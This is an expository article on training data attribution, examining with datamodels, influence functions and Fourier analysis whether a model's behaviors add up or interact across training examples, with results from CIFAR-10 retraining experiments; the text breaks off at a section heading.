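# Are model behaviors additive or highly interactive functions of the training set?

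## What does it mean for a behavior to be a function of the training set?

A machine-learning model gets most of its behavior from examples. Its developers collect a training set, such as millions of web pages or thousands of sample conversations, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the outputs fit those examples. A different training set leads to different parameters and often to different behavior. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock might explain it if its developers had left certain conversations out of the training set.

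Training data attribution traces a model's behavior back to its training data. Researchers ask which examples are responsible for a behavior and what would happen without them. The answers depend on how the examples combine. A behavior might be close to additive, with each example contributing a fixed amount whatever else the model trains on, or it might be highly interactive, so that the same example matters a great deal in one training set and not at all in another. Developers who hope to shape a model's values by choosing its data need to know which is closer to the truth.

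### One outcome for each subset

The question becomes exact once we fix a pool of candidate data, a training procedure and a behavior to measure, as Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did in *Datamodels*. The pool is made up of units, each of which is either included in the training set or left out as a whole. A unit can be a single example, but Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, also treated all the patient records from one health center as a unit, and Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, used whole training tasks. Everything outside the pool stays the same, so if the pool holds only the conversations from the last stage of training, the web pages from earlier stages count as part of the procedure.

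For a pool of *d* units, the inclusion vector **z** = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d) has a 1 for each unit in the training set and a 0 for each unit left out. Training a model on the included units and measuring the behavior gives one number, the outcome *v*(**z**). The behavior is a function of the training set in the sense that each inclusion vector has an outcome. There are 2^*d* inclusion vectors, so a pool of 24 units has 16,777,216 subsets, far too many to train a model on each. If the function is additive, though, 25 numbers describe it completely, a baseline and one effect for each unit.

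A model's behavior also depends on chance. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no function of the data can account for this difference. Researchers can fix every random choice and study a single model, but they more commonly average over random seeds, the numbers that set those choices. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, suggest training about 10 to 50 models on each subset. The outcome is then the average behavior of models trained on that subset.

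Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure the behavior. The simplest score is a rate, such as the fraction of 100 requests that the model refuses. A rate *q* cannot go above 1, so another document can raise a rate of 0.98 by at most 0.02. The log-odds, log(*q*/(1−*q*)), has no such ceiling. It equals 0 when *q* is 0.5, 1 when *q* is about 0.73, and 2 when *q* is about 0.88. Suppose two documents each add 1 to the log-odds, starting from a rate of 0.5. Whichever is added first raises the rate by 23 percentage points and the other raises it by only 15, so their effects are exactly additive in log-odds but less than additive in the rate.

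For classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes, Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one. They preferred it to recording only whether the model was right because it preserves the model's degree of confidence, and because their fitting method, least squares, works poorly on yes-or-no data. The margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's probability to that of the most likely wrong class. With only two classes, it is the log-odds.

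### Two definitions of influence

The influence of a unit is the change in the outcome when that unit alone goes in or comes out. The direct way to measure it is ablation, which means removing data and retraining. Removing one unit at a time from the full pool gives the leave-one-out influence of unit *i*:

*v*(all units) − *v*(all units except *i*).

Measuring one example's effect by retraining is simple but takes many training runs, because the effect is usually small compared with the random variation between runs. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of runs needed for *n* units of training data grows at least as fast as *n*/σ², where σ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

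The other definition considers a slight change in a unit's weight instead of its removal. The weight multiplies the unit's share of the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A weight of 1 means that the unit is present as usual, and 0 means that it is absent. Influence is the derivative of the outcome with respect to this weight, taken at the full training set. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this idea from classical statistics to modern models. It estimates the derivative from the slope and curvature of the loss, without retraining, and extrapolates linearly to predict the effect of removing the unit completely.

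The derivative at weight 1 estimates the effect of deleting a document well when the outcome is nearly linear in the document's weight. But if the document reaches its full effect at weight 0.5, the derivative at weight 1 is zero, even though deleting the document would remove the whole effect.

The same linear approximation explains why so many attribution methods produce sums. Adding up derivatives gives an additive estimate for any group of units, but *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining itself. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that any method that sums a fixed list of scores to predict behavior for different subsets can only make additive predictions. Such scores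 are therefore not evidence that behavior is additive, and testing whether it is requires comparing their sums with the behavior of retrained models.

### Two documents, four outcomes

An outcome is additive if it equals a constant plus one fixed contribution for each unit present:

*v*(**z**) = *c*₀ + *c*₁*z*₁ + … + *c*_d*z*_d.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate contributions don't account for. The simplest case has two documents, A and B. The outcome is how often a model correctly names the town where a certain company's founder was born. The table gives this rate for each of the four possible training sets under four idealized rules.

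| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Influence of A with B absent | Influence of A with B present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR (either suffices) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The last column is *v*(both) − *v*(A only) − *v*(B only) + *v*(neither). This equals the influence of A with B present minus the influence of A with B absent, so an interaction between two units is the amount by which one changes the influence of the other.

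The AND rule holds if document A names the founder and document B gives the founder's birthplace, because the behavior requires both facts. Such documents are complementary, meaning that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The OR rule holds if A and B are copies of one article that names the town, because either copy is enough. Such documents are redundant, meaning that each adds less when the other is present. XOR is an artificial extreme in which either document alone produces the behavior but the two together do not.

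As formulas, AND is *z*_A*z*_B, OR is *z*_A + *z*_B − *z*_A*z*_B, and XOR is *z*_A + *z*_B − 2*z*_A*z*_B. The coefficient of the product *z*_A*z*_B is the interaction. With more units, the formula can also include products of three or more variables. Heidari and colleagues prove that every function of the inclusion vector has exactly one such expansion.

In the OR row, when the training set contains both documents, removing both drops the rate from 1 to 0, but removing either one alone leaves it at 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives each document an influence of zero, and an investigator who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that neither document affected the behavior. The derivative has the same problem if the formula also holds for fractional weights, because the slope of the OR formula in *z*_A is 1 − *z*_B, which is zero when B is present.

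Statisticians call this problem masking, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces discussion of it back to 1980. Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a large-scale version in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*. In their model, the training examples fall into groups, and one example from a group has the same effect as the whole group. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out influence of every example in the pool is exactly zero.

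In the AND row, the additive prediction is too large rather than too small. Each document has a leave-one-out influence of 1, so adding the two gives a predicted drop of 2 when both are removed, but the rate can fall only by 1.

One fix is to average a unit's influence over many training sets instead of measuring it only at the full one. This fixes the problem for OR, where influences of 1 and 0 average to 0.5. But the average is also 0.5 for the sum and for AND, so three different rules get the same score, while XOR gets zero. Saunshi and colleagues show that such averages correspond to the single-unit Fourier coefficients of the outcome, and the information that separates the rules is in the coefficients for pairs and larger sets.

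Training points can interact even in a model as simple as a straight line fitted to data. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) study how the slope of such a line changes when a set of points is removed. The change is a fraction whose numerator adds up the pull of the removed points and whose denominator measures the spread of the remaining points. Both are sums over points, but dividing one by the other makes the change in slope non-additive. In one example with five points, the point with the largest individual influence is not in the most influential set of three. The three points in that set each have modest influence alone, but removing them together flattens the line.

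Heo and colleagues derive a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes. Two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because examples with different labels together locate the boundary between the classes. We should therefore expect some interaction almost everywhere, but its size is still an open question.

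### Few or many is a separate question

People often describe a behavior as coming from "a handful of bad documents" or as "spread through the whole dataset". These phrases describe how many units matter, which is separate from whether the units' effects add or interact. A behavior can depend on few units or many, and in either case their effects can add or interact.

| | Contributions add | Contributions interact |
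|---|---|---|
| **Few units matter** | Four reviews are the only documents that mention a restaurant. Each raises the log-odds of a recommendation by the same amount, whichever others are present. | One document names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace. The model needs both to answer. |
| **Many units matter** | Each of 100,000 sample replies makes a formal tone very slightly more likely. | Any 1,000 of 100,000 formal replies are enough to make the tone fully formal, and the rest add nothing. |

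The influence of a single unit is a poor guide to which cell a behavior belongs in. In both lower cells, removing one reply changes almost nothing. Removing one of two duplicate articles also changes almost nothing, even though only those two units matter. Removing more units helps distinguish the cases. Deleting a random tenth of 100,000 replies removes a tenth of the total effect if the replies contribute equally to a sum, but none of it if any 1,000 replies are enough to produce the full effect.

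Conversely, a count of important units does not show how their effects combine. For half of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled images, Ilyas and colleagues could make models misclassify the photograph by removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for it. That is less than 0.4 percent of the 50,000 training images, so a small fraction of the units can decide an outcome. The count alone does not show whether the removed images had separate effects that added up or were near-duplicates that all had to be removed together.

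### Why the form matters for values

Work on language models usually defines "values" in practical terms. For example, *where do llm values come from* treats them as the normative considerations that affect a model's answers to subjective questions. A developer can observe them in what the model refuses, whether it deceives, and which side it favors. The obvious way to change them through data is to score each training example for its contribution to an unwanted behavior, delete or down-weight the worst examples, and retrain.

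If contributions add and the scores are accurate, deleting the *k* examples with the highest scores lowers the outcome more than deleting any other *k* would. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) says that additive scores are attractive because of this convenience, but that they ignore interactions and count near-duplicates more than once. If contributions interact, an example with a score of zero may be one of many that sustain a behavior, and an example that was harmless in one mixture may be harmful in another.

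The same problem arises when choosing which data to keep. One case of Bai and Zhi's model has ten equal groups of interchangeable examples and room to keep ten examples. When the pool is large, picking by fixed scores covers about 6.5 groups on average, because some picks come from groups that are already covered. Rescoring after each pick covers all ten groups.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried the score-and-delete procedure on the language model OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 25,000 documents, scored the documents for behaviors such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again. For most behaviors this did no better than removing the same number of documents at random, though refusal was the main exception.

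Failing to beat random removal does not by itself establish interaction, because no ranking could beat it if every document contributed equally to a sum. Another experiment points more toward redundancy, because most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned on coding problems alone. Their best guess is that the model had already acquired an assistant-like character in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning data of this kind brings it out. If so, the behaviors would follow an OR rule over the thousands of fine-tuning documents.

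## How does Fourier analysis measure interaction, and how can it be tested?

The formula for AND, *z*_A*z*_B, shows that the behavior needs both documents, but not how much of the variation in the outcome a sum of separate effects would miss. The product can equal 1 only when *z*_A does, so the two are correlated across random training sets, and the variation cannot be divided cleanly between document A and the pair. Fourier analysis rewrites the outcome as a sum of uncorrelated terms, so the outcome's variance splits exactly into parts from single units, pairs, triples, and so on.

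Mathematicians developed these tools for functions of many yes-or-no inputs, such as voting rules. The standard textbook is O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021). Saunshi and colleagues applied the tools to training data, using the inclusion vector as the input.

### The Fourier expansion

A random training set includes each unit independently with probability *p*, the sampling rate. Let *x*_i = 2*z*_i − 1, which is +1 if unit *i* is present and −1 if it is absent, and let *f*(**x**) be the outcome. Each *x*_i then has mean μ = 2*p* − 1 and variance σ² = 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the rescaled variable (*x*_i − μ)/σ has mean 0 and variance 1.

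For any set *S* of units, let φ_S(**x**) be the product of (*x*_i − μ)/σ over the units *i* in *S*. For the empty set, φ is 1. When *p* = 1/2, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so φ_S is +1 if an even number of the units in *S* are missing from the training set and −1 if an odd number are missing.

Every outcome has exactly one expansion in these terms:

*f*(**x**) = Σ *f̂*(*S*) φ_S(**x**),

where the sum runs over all 2^*d* sets of units. The number *f̂*(*S*) is the Fourier coefficient of *S*, and the number of units in *S* is the degree of the term. Degree one covers single units, and higher degrees cover interactions.

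The terms are useful because they are orthogonal, meaning that the average of φ_Sφ_T over random training sets is zero whenever *S* and *T* are different. At least one unit then belongs to only one of the sets. Its factor appears once in the product, averages zero, and is independent of the other factors, so the whole product averages zero. If *S* = *T*, every factor appears squared and averages 1. Multiplying the expansion by φ_S and averaging therefore eliminates every term except the one for *S*, so *f̂*(*S*) is the average of *f*(**x**)φ_S(**x**).

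Squaring the expansion and averaging gives Parseval's identity:

average of *f*² = Σ *f̂*(*S*)².

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean outcome, so the squared coefficients of all the other sets add up to the variance. The weight at degree *k*, written *B*_k, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets of *k* units. *B*₀ is the squared mean, *B*₁ is the variance from single units, and *B*≥2, the total weight at degree two and above, is the variance from interactions.

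### Spectra of simple rules

For the two-document rules at *p* = 1/2, we can find the coefficients by substituting *z* = (1 + *x*)/2. For example, AND becomes (1 + *x*_A)(1 + *x*_B)/4, which has four coefficients of 0.25.

| Rule | Mean | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Coefficient of the pair | Variance | Share of variance at degree one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |
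| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 67% |
| OR | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 67% |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |

The coefficient of the pair is one quarter of the interaction defined earlier. In a larger pool, it is one quarter of the pair's average interaction over random choices of the rest of the training set. Its sign distinguishes complementary units from redundant ones. Squaring the coefficients to get weights removes the sign, so AND and OR have identical weights at degrees one and two. Knowing that a third of the variance comes from interactions therefore doesn't show whether the units are complementary or redundant.

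A fairly good linear fit is weak evidence of additivity. In the table, a sum of separate effects explains two thirds of the variance of AND, even though neither document has any effect without the other.

The share of variance at degree one falls quickly as a behavior needs more units. If the behavior needs all of *k* units, the outcome is the product of *k* factors (1 + *x*_i)/2, and each of the 2^*k* subsets of those units has the same coefficient, 2^−*k*. The nonempty subsets therefore contribute equally to the variance. There are 2^*k* − 1 of them, and *k* contain a single unit, so the degree-one share is *k*/(2^*k* − 1). This is 43 percent for three units, 16 percent for five and about 1 percent for ten.

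The ten-unit rule also has almost no variance. Only one in 1,024 random halves of the pool contains all ten units, so a datamodel that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of about 0.001, which looks nearly perfect. A researcher who trained one model on each of 1,000 random halves would have a 38 percent chance of never seeing the behavior, yet a model trained on the whole pool would show it every time. A small average error therefore cannot rule out a rare trigger that needs many units.

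Heavy redundancy is hard to detect for the same reason. If any one of ten copies of a document is enough to produce a behavior, only one in 1,024 models trained on random halves of the data will lack it, and again about 1 percent of the tiny variance is at degree one. With thousands of interchangeable documents, almost every such model would show the behavior, so the experiment couldn't show where it came from.

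### What the best linear datamodel captures

A linear datamodel predicts the outcome as θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + … + θ_d*z*_d. The best one minimizes mean squared error over random training sets at rate *p*. Saunshi and colleagues proved exactly what its coefficients are and how much error remains.

The proof rewrites the datamodel in Fourier terms. Since *z*_i = *p* + (σ/2)(*x*_i − μ)/σ, the datamodel is a constant, θ₀ + *p*Σθ_i, plus σθ_i/2 times the Fourier term for each single unit. It has no terms of degree two or higher. Subtracting it from *f* and applying Parseval's identity to the difference gives

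mean squared error = (*f̂*(∅) − θ₀ − *p*Σθ_i)² + Σ(*f̂*({*i*}) − σθ_i/2)² + *B*≥2.

The first two parts are zero when θ_i = (2/σ)*f̂*({*i*}) and θ₀ equals the mean outcome minus *p*Σθ_i. The coefficients don't affect *B*≥2, so the residual of the best linear datamodel is exactly the weight at degree two and above.

The coefficients also equal average influences. Adding unit *i* to a training set changes *x*_i from −1 to +1 and so raises (*x*_i − μ)/σ by 2/σ. Terms that do not involve *i* stay the same. The influence of *i* in a particular training set is therefore

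(2/σ) Σ *f̂*(*S*) φ_{S∖i}(**x**),

where the sum runs over the sets that contain *i*, and *S*∖*i* means *S* without *i*. Averaged over random training sets, every term vanishes except the one for *S* = {*i*}, which leaves (2/σ)*f̂*({*i*}).

Ilyas and colleagues had already proved a special case, for *p* = 1/2 and one kind of penalized fit. The general theorem explains why a datamodel's coefficients can be meaningful even when its predictions are poor. For AND at *p* = 1/2, each document's coefficient is 0.5, which is its correct average influence. The constant term is −0.25, so the datamodel predicts −0.25 with neither document, 0.25 with either one and 0.75 with both. Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the residual is 0.25², or 0.0625.

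By the same formula, a unit's influence varies between training sets only because of interactions. The variance of that influence is 4/σ² times the total weight on sets that contain the unit and at least one other. If the residual is zero, each unit has the same influence in every training set, so a single score describes that influence completely. When the residual is large, the scores of at least some units average over quite different effects.

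Researchers often fit datamodels with the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, so that they can estimate many coefficients from a limited number of training runs. Saunshi and colleagues show that this penalty moves each single-unit Fourier coefficient toward zero by λ/σ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that in absolute value. A lasso datamodel with few nonzero coefficients is therefore poor evidence that few units matter. If 100,000 sample replies each made a formal tone very slightly more likely, a moderate penalty could set all of their coefficients to zero. A penalty on the squared coefficients instead multiplies them all by the same factor, 1/(1 + 4λ/σ²), which preserves their relative sizes.

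### Estimating the residual from overlapping training sets

The obvious way to measure the residual is to fit a linear datamodel and check its predictions on new random subsets. This can take a number of training runs proportional to *d*, the number of coefficients to estimate. Saunshi and colleagues showed how to estimate the residual without fitting the datamodel, using a quantity called noise stability.

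A second training set, **x′**, can be built from a random training set **x** by keeping each unit's original inclusion decision with probability ρ and otherwise redrawing it, including the unit with probability *p*. Both training sets have the same expected size. On average they share a fraction *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) of their units. At *p* = 0.5, this fraction is 50 percent when ρ = 0, 60 percent when ρ = 0.2 and 100 percent when ρ = 1.

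The noise stability *h*(ρ) is the average of *f*(**x**)*f*(**x′**) over such pairs. A Fourier term for *k* units contributes to this average only if the procedure keeps all *k* original decisions, because a fresh decision for any one of them makes the product average zero. The chance of keeping all *k* is ρ^*k*, so

*h*(ρ) = Σ ρ^|*S*| *f̂*(*S*)² = *B*₀ + *B*₁ρ + *B*₂ρ² + ….

Interactions among many units disappear fastest as the overlap shrinks. For AND at *p* = 1/2, *h*(ρ) is (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)/16, and for XOR it is (1 + ρ²)/4, which has no linear term.

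Even one value of ρ limits the residual. Let *h̄*(ρ) = *h*(ρ)/*h*(1), so that the total weight is 1, and call *B*≥2 divided by the total weight the normalized residual. Weight at degrees zero and one can survive in full, but weight at degree two or more shrinks by a factor of at least ρ². Therefore

normalized residual ≤ (1 − *h̄*(ρ))/(1 − ρ²).

If *h̄*(0.1) is 0.95, for example, the normalized residual is at most about 0.05. Saunshi and colleagues offer an intuition for why stability might be high in practice. Each of two overlapping training sets consists of a shared core plus its own random addition, and with plenty of data these additions should not change test behavior much.

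The bound is loose for outcomes that vary a lot. An additive outcome with mean zero has *h̄*(ρ) = ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.91 even though the true residual is zero. High stability at a small ρ mostly reflects a large constant term, because the overlap is too small for even single-unit effects to contribute much.

A better estimate uses several values of ρ:

1. For each of a few small values of ρ, draw many pairs of overlapping subsets, train on both members of each pair, and average the product of their outcomes.
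2. Fit a polynomial in ρ with nonnegative coefficients to these averages. Its constant and linear coefficients estimate *B*₀ and *B*₁.
3. Estimate the total weight, *h*(1), which is the average squared outcome.
4. Subtract *B*₀ and *B*₁ from the total. What remains is the estimate of *B*≥2.

*B*₁ is the slope of *h* at ρ = 0, so estimating it means dividing a small difference by a small ρ. At ρ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in *h* becomes an error of about 0.1 in the slope. A larger ρ reduces this problem but increases the contribution of higher-degree weight to the estimate. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, with a polynomial of degree two and ρ = √ε, a number of runs proportional to 1/ε³ is enough to estimate the residual of a bounded outcome to within ε with high probability.

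The number of runs the polynomial method needs does not depend on the size of the pool. Fitting the datamodel by ordinary regression can take a number of runs proportional to *d*/ε². Ignoring constants, for a pool of 50,000 units and an error of 0.1, regression would take 5 million runs and the polynomial method 1,000. This advantage shrinks as the required accuracy rises, and regression needs fewer runs when the pool has fewer than about 1/ε units. The polynomial method gives only a total, so it does not identify which units interact or whether they are redundant or complementary.

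If each outcome still contains noise from the random seed after averaging, squaring it adds the variance of that noise to *h*(1). The noise adds nothing on average to products of outcomes from separately trained models, so the subtraction in the last step would count the variance as interaction. This error can be avoided by training two models on the same subset with different seeds and multiplying their outcomes, instead of squaring one outcome.

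### A test on 1,000 images

Saunshi and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 photographs. With a pool of 10,000 training images and *p* = 0.5, each model trained on about 5,000 images, and test accuracy averaged about 71 percent. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten models with different seeds on every subset, for a total of 12,000 models per ρ at about 30 seconds per model. They used the same models for all 1,000 test photographs, treating the margin on each photograph as a separate outcome.

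Almost half of the photographs had an estimated normalized residual below 0.1. Polynomials of degree two and three gave similar estimates. The choice of ρ mattered somewhat more. Replacing 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.05 and 0.1 gave estimates whose rank correlation with the originals was about 0.8. The fit was best for photographs that the models classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and much worse for those near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

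These results are weaker evidence of additivity than they seem, because the normalized residual divides by the total weight, which includes the squared mean. Saunshi and colleagues note that their linear approximations include constant outcomes. Suppose a photograph's margin has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, all of it from interactions. The normalized residual is then 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, even though no unit has any average influence.

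The constant term seems to be large for many of the photographs. About 44 percent had a normalized noise stability above 0.9. Noise stability multiplies the weight of every other term by ρ or less, so even at ρ = 0.2, the largest value for which pairs were trained, a stability of 0.9 requires the squared mean to make up at least 87.5 percent of the total weight. For these photographs, a datamodel with no information about the training set would already have a normalized error of 0.125 or less.

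The normalization alone could also produce the pattern near the decision boundary. If every photograph had a variance of 1, half of it from interactions, the normalized residual would be 0.05 at an average margin of 3 and 0.5 at an average margin of 0. Photographs near the boundary would look far more interactive even though interactions made up the same share of the variance everywhere. Dividing *B*≥2 by the variance, *B*₁ + *B*≥2, would show whether that share really rises near the boundary, with no additional training runs.

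### Behaviors that are strictly yes or no

When the random seed is fixed, some behaviors are either present or absent. For example, a model trained on a given subset either reveals a certain password or does not. Additivity is a much stricter condition for such behaviors than for a margin.

An exactly additive yes-or-no behavior is either constant or decided by a single unit. Suppose two units had nonzero contributions, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Depending on which of them are present, the outcome would be *c*₀, *c*₀ + *c*₁, *c*₀ + *c*₂ or *c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂. At least three of these numbers are different, but a yes-or-no outcome can take only two values, so at most one unit can contribute.

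The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem extends this to behaviors that are only nearly additive, provided the outcome has exactly two values and *p* = 1/2. *FKN, first proof, rewritten* (Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, 2021) gives a version in which the outcome is 0 or 1 and δ is the weight above degree one. In that version, either the behavior is nearly constant, with a frequency within *K′*δ of 0 or 1, or some single unit's presence or absence predicts it with an error rate of at most *K*δ. The constants *K* and *K′* do not depend on the number of units in the pool.

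O'Donnell proves the theorem for outcomes coded as −1 and +1, which makes the total weight 1. The proof compares the outcome with its degree-one part, ℓ = Σ *f̂*({*i*})*x*_i. If nearly all the weight is at degree one, ℓ is close to the outcome in most training sets. The outcome is always −1 or +1, so ℓ² must usually be close to 1. But ℓ² contains a cross term 2*f̂*({*i*})*f̂*({*j*})*x*_i*x*_j for every pair of units, and these terms vary from one training set to another. If a degree-two polynomial varies substantially, it does so on more than a tiny fraction of training sets, so the cross terms must be small overall. Since the squared coefficients add up to nearly 1, one of them must be close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

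O'Donnell shows that, for small δ, the behavior disagrees with that one unit in only about δ/4 of random training sets. The behavior could instead be nearly constant, and this possibility matters just as much in practice. The rule that needs ten units together satisfies the theorem in this way, because it is present in only one random half in 1,024.

### Majorities and rare behaviors

A behavior that depends equally on many units cannot come close to the additive limit. An example is a majority rule, where the behavior appears when more than half of the relevant units are present. With three units, 75 percent of the variance is at degree one, and this share falls toward 2/π, or about 64 percent, as the number of units grows.

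The rest of the variance is spread over many degrees. In the limit, by O'Donnell's formulas, about 11 percent is at degree three, 5 percent is at degree five, and roughly 5 percent is above degree 100. All the interaction comes from applying a threshold to the number of units present, which is a plain sum. None of it reflects a special relationship between particular documents.

Majority is essentially the most additive a yes-or-no behavior can be when no single unit dominates. According to the 2/π theorem, if no single-unit coefficient is larger than ε in size, the weight at degree one is at most 2/π plus a correction proportional to ε. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) improves the correction to one proportional to ε² and shows that majority attains this rate. So if a yes-or-no behavior appears in half of random training sets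 and no unit dominates, at least about 36 percent of its variance comes from interactions.

For rare behaviors the limit is much lower, whether or not one unit stands out. Suppose a behavior is coded as 0 or 1 and appears in a fraction α of random training sets, with α at most 1/2. Its weight at degree one is then at most 2α² ln(1/α), while its total variance is α(1 − α), which is far larger when α is small. At a frequency of 1 percent, the separate effects of all units can together account for at most about 9 percent of the variance, and at 0.1 percent for at most 1.4 percent. *On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (2025) uses related bounds to sharpen the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem for behaviors with a known frequency.

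A large residual for a yes-or-no behavior may therefore mean only that the behavior switches on when an additive score passes a threshold. O'Donnell gives a partial test for this explanation. With outcomes coded as −1 and +1, every rule that compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold has at least half of its total Fourier weight at degrees zero and one. If more than half is at degree two or above, as with XOR, no such rule can reproduce the behavior.

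By Chow's theorem, a threshold rule is the only yes-or-no function with its particular mean and single-unit coefficients. The coefficients of the best linear datamodel therefore determine the behavior completely, even though the datamodel's predictions leave a third of the variance unexplained. This requires exact coefficients, but real experiments provide only estimates.

### When few units are enough

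The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem covers behaviors with almost no interaction. Friedgut's junta theorem allows more interaction but gives a weaker conclusion, that the behavior depends mostly on a limited number of units. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.

In the theorem, an input's influence on a yes-or-no function is the probability that flipping that input changes the result, as defined in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (Keller and Lifshitz, 2017). We call this the flip probability to distinguish it from the average change in the outcome. It counts changes in either direction, so under XOR each document has a flip probability of 1 even though the average change is zero. The total influence is the sum of the flip probabilities, which is also the expected number of units that would each change the behavior if added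 or removed alone.

With outcomes coded as −1 and +1, total influence is *B*₁ + 2*B*₂ + 3*B*₃ + …, the average degree of the Fourier weight. This is the slope of the noise stability *h*(ρ) at ρ = 1, and *B*₁ is the slope at ρ = 0. In principle, then, we can measure how sensitive a behavior is to small changes in the data with pairs of nearly identical training sets, and how much of it is additive with pairs that overlap only slightly more than expected by chance.

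Friedgut proved in 1998 that if the total influence is at most *M*, the behavior agrees with a function of at most 2^(*CM*/ε) units on all but a fraction ε of random training sets, where *C* is a constant. This bound does not depend on the size of the pool, and the function can be any rule, however interactive.

The exponential makes the theorem hard to use on real training sets. If *C* were 1, a total influence of 2 and an error of 10 percent would give a limit of about a million units, more than many fine-tuning datasets contain. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, note that the theorem becomes useless once total influence grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. Majority's total influence does grow faster, at about 0.8 times the square root of the number of units. For a pool of 10,000 units it is about 80, while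 the logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.

Low total influence does not rule out rare triggers either. A behavior that appears only when ten specific units are all present has a total influence of only about 0.02. A function that always predicts the behavior is absent agrees with it on 99.9 percent of random halves.

### Why real-valued outcomes escape these limits

All of these theorems depend on the outcome having exactly two values. *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube* (Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues, 2006) gives a simple example of an outcome with more values, the sum of all the *x*_i divided by √*d*. Its variance is 1, all of it at degree one, yet every unit has only a small effect and no small group of units comes close to determining the result. A margin or log-odds can likewise be perfectly additive and depend on the whole dataset.

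A behavior that is yes or no for each trained model becomes a rate between 0 and 1 when researchers average over random seeds, and the theorems for yes-or-no outcomes no longer apply. For outcomes confined to a fixed range, Dinur and colleagues prove a much weaker limit. Such an outcome must have some weight above degree *k* unless it depends mainly on a number of units that is at most exponential in *k*. The guaranteed weight shrinks roughly like exp(−*k*² log *k*), whereas for yes-or-no outcomes it shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*k*. An experiment could easily miss interactions as small as those the weaker limit guarantees.

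The range still restricts what an additive rate can look like. If 100,000 replies contribute equally and their contributions add up to a rate of 1, each contributes 0.00001. The rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.0016 across random halves of the data, so it is almost always close to 0.5. If a rate varies widely between random halves of a large dataset, equal and additive contributions from all the units cannot explain it.

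## What did retraining on random subsets show?

Much of the support for the additive view comes from one experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of their training data. Linear datamodels, which add up a weight for each training example included, predicted the classifiers' outputs very well.

### A datamodel for each photograph

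In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small neural networks from scratch, each on a different random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Training one network took 17 seconds. The networks averaged about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent for networks trained on every image. A parallel experiment used 150,000 networks and 21,404 images from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite photographs labeled by land use. This task was much harder, and accuracy was 26 percent with half the data and 34 percent with all of it.

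For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used the lasso to fit a linear datamodel that predicts the margin on that photograph. Each datamodel has 50,000 coefficients, one per training image. The same 300,000 training runs supplied data for all the datamodels, because every network produced a margin for every photograph.

To test the datamodels, the researchers drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each half and averaged the margins. Across all photographs and subsets, the correlation between the predicted and average margins was above 0.99, where 1 would mean that all the points fell on a straight line.

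The training images with the largest positive coefficients usually looked like the test photograph and belonged to its class, while those with the most negative coefficients looked similar but belonged to other classes. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each test photograph beside the ten training images with the largest coefficients. For about 10 percent of the test photographs, most annotators judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene.

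### Removing chosen images

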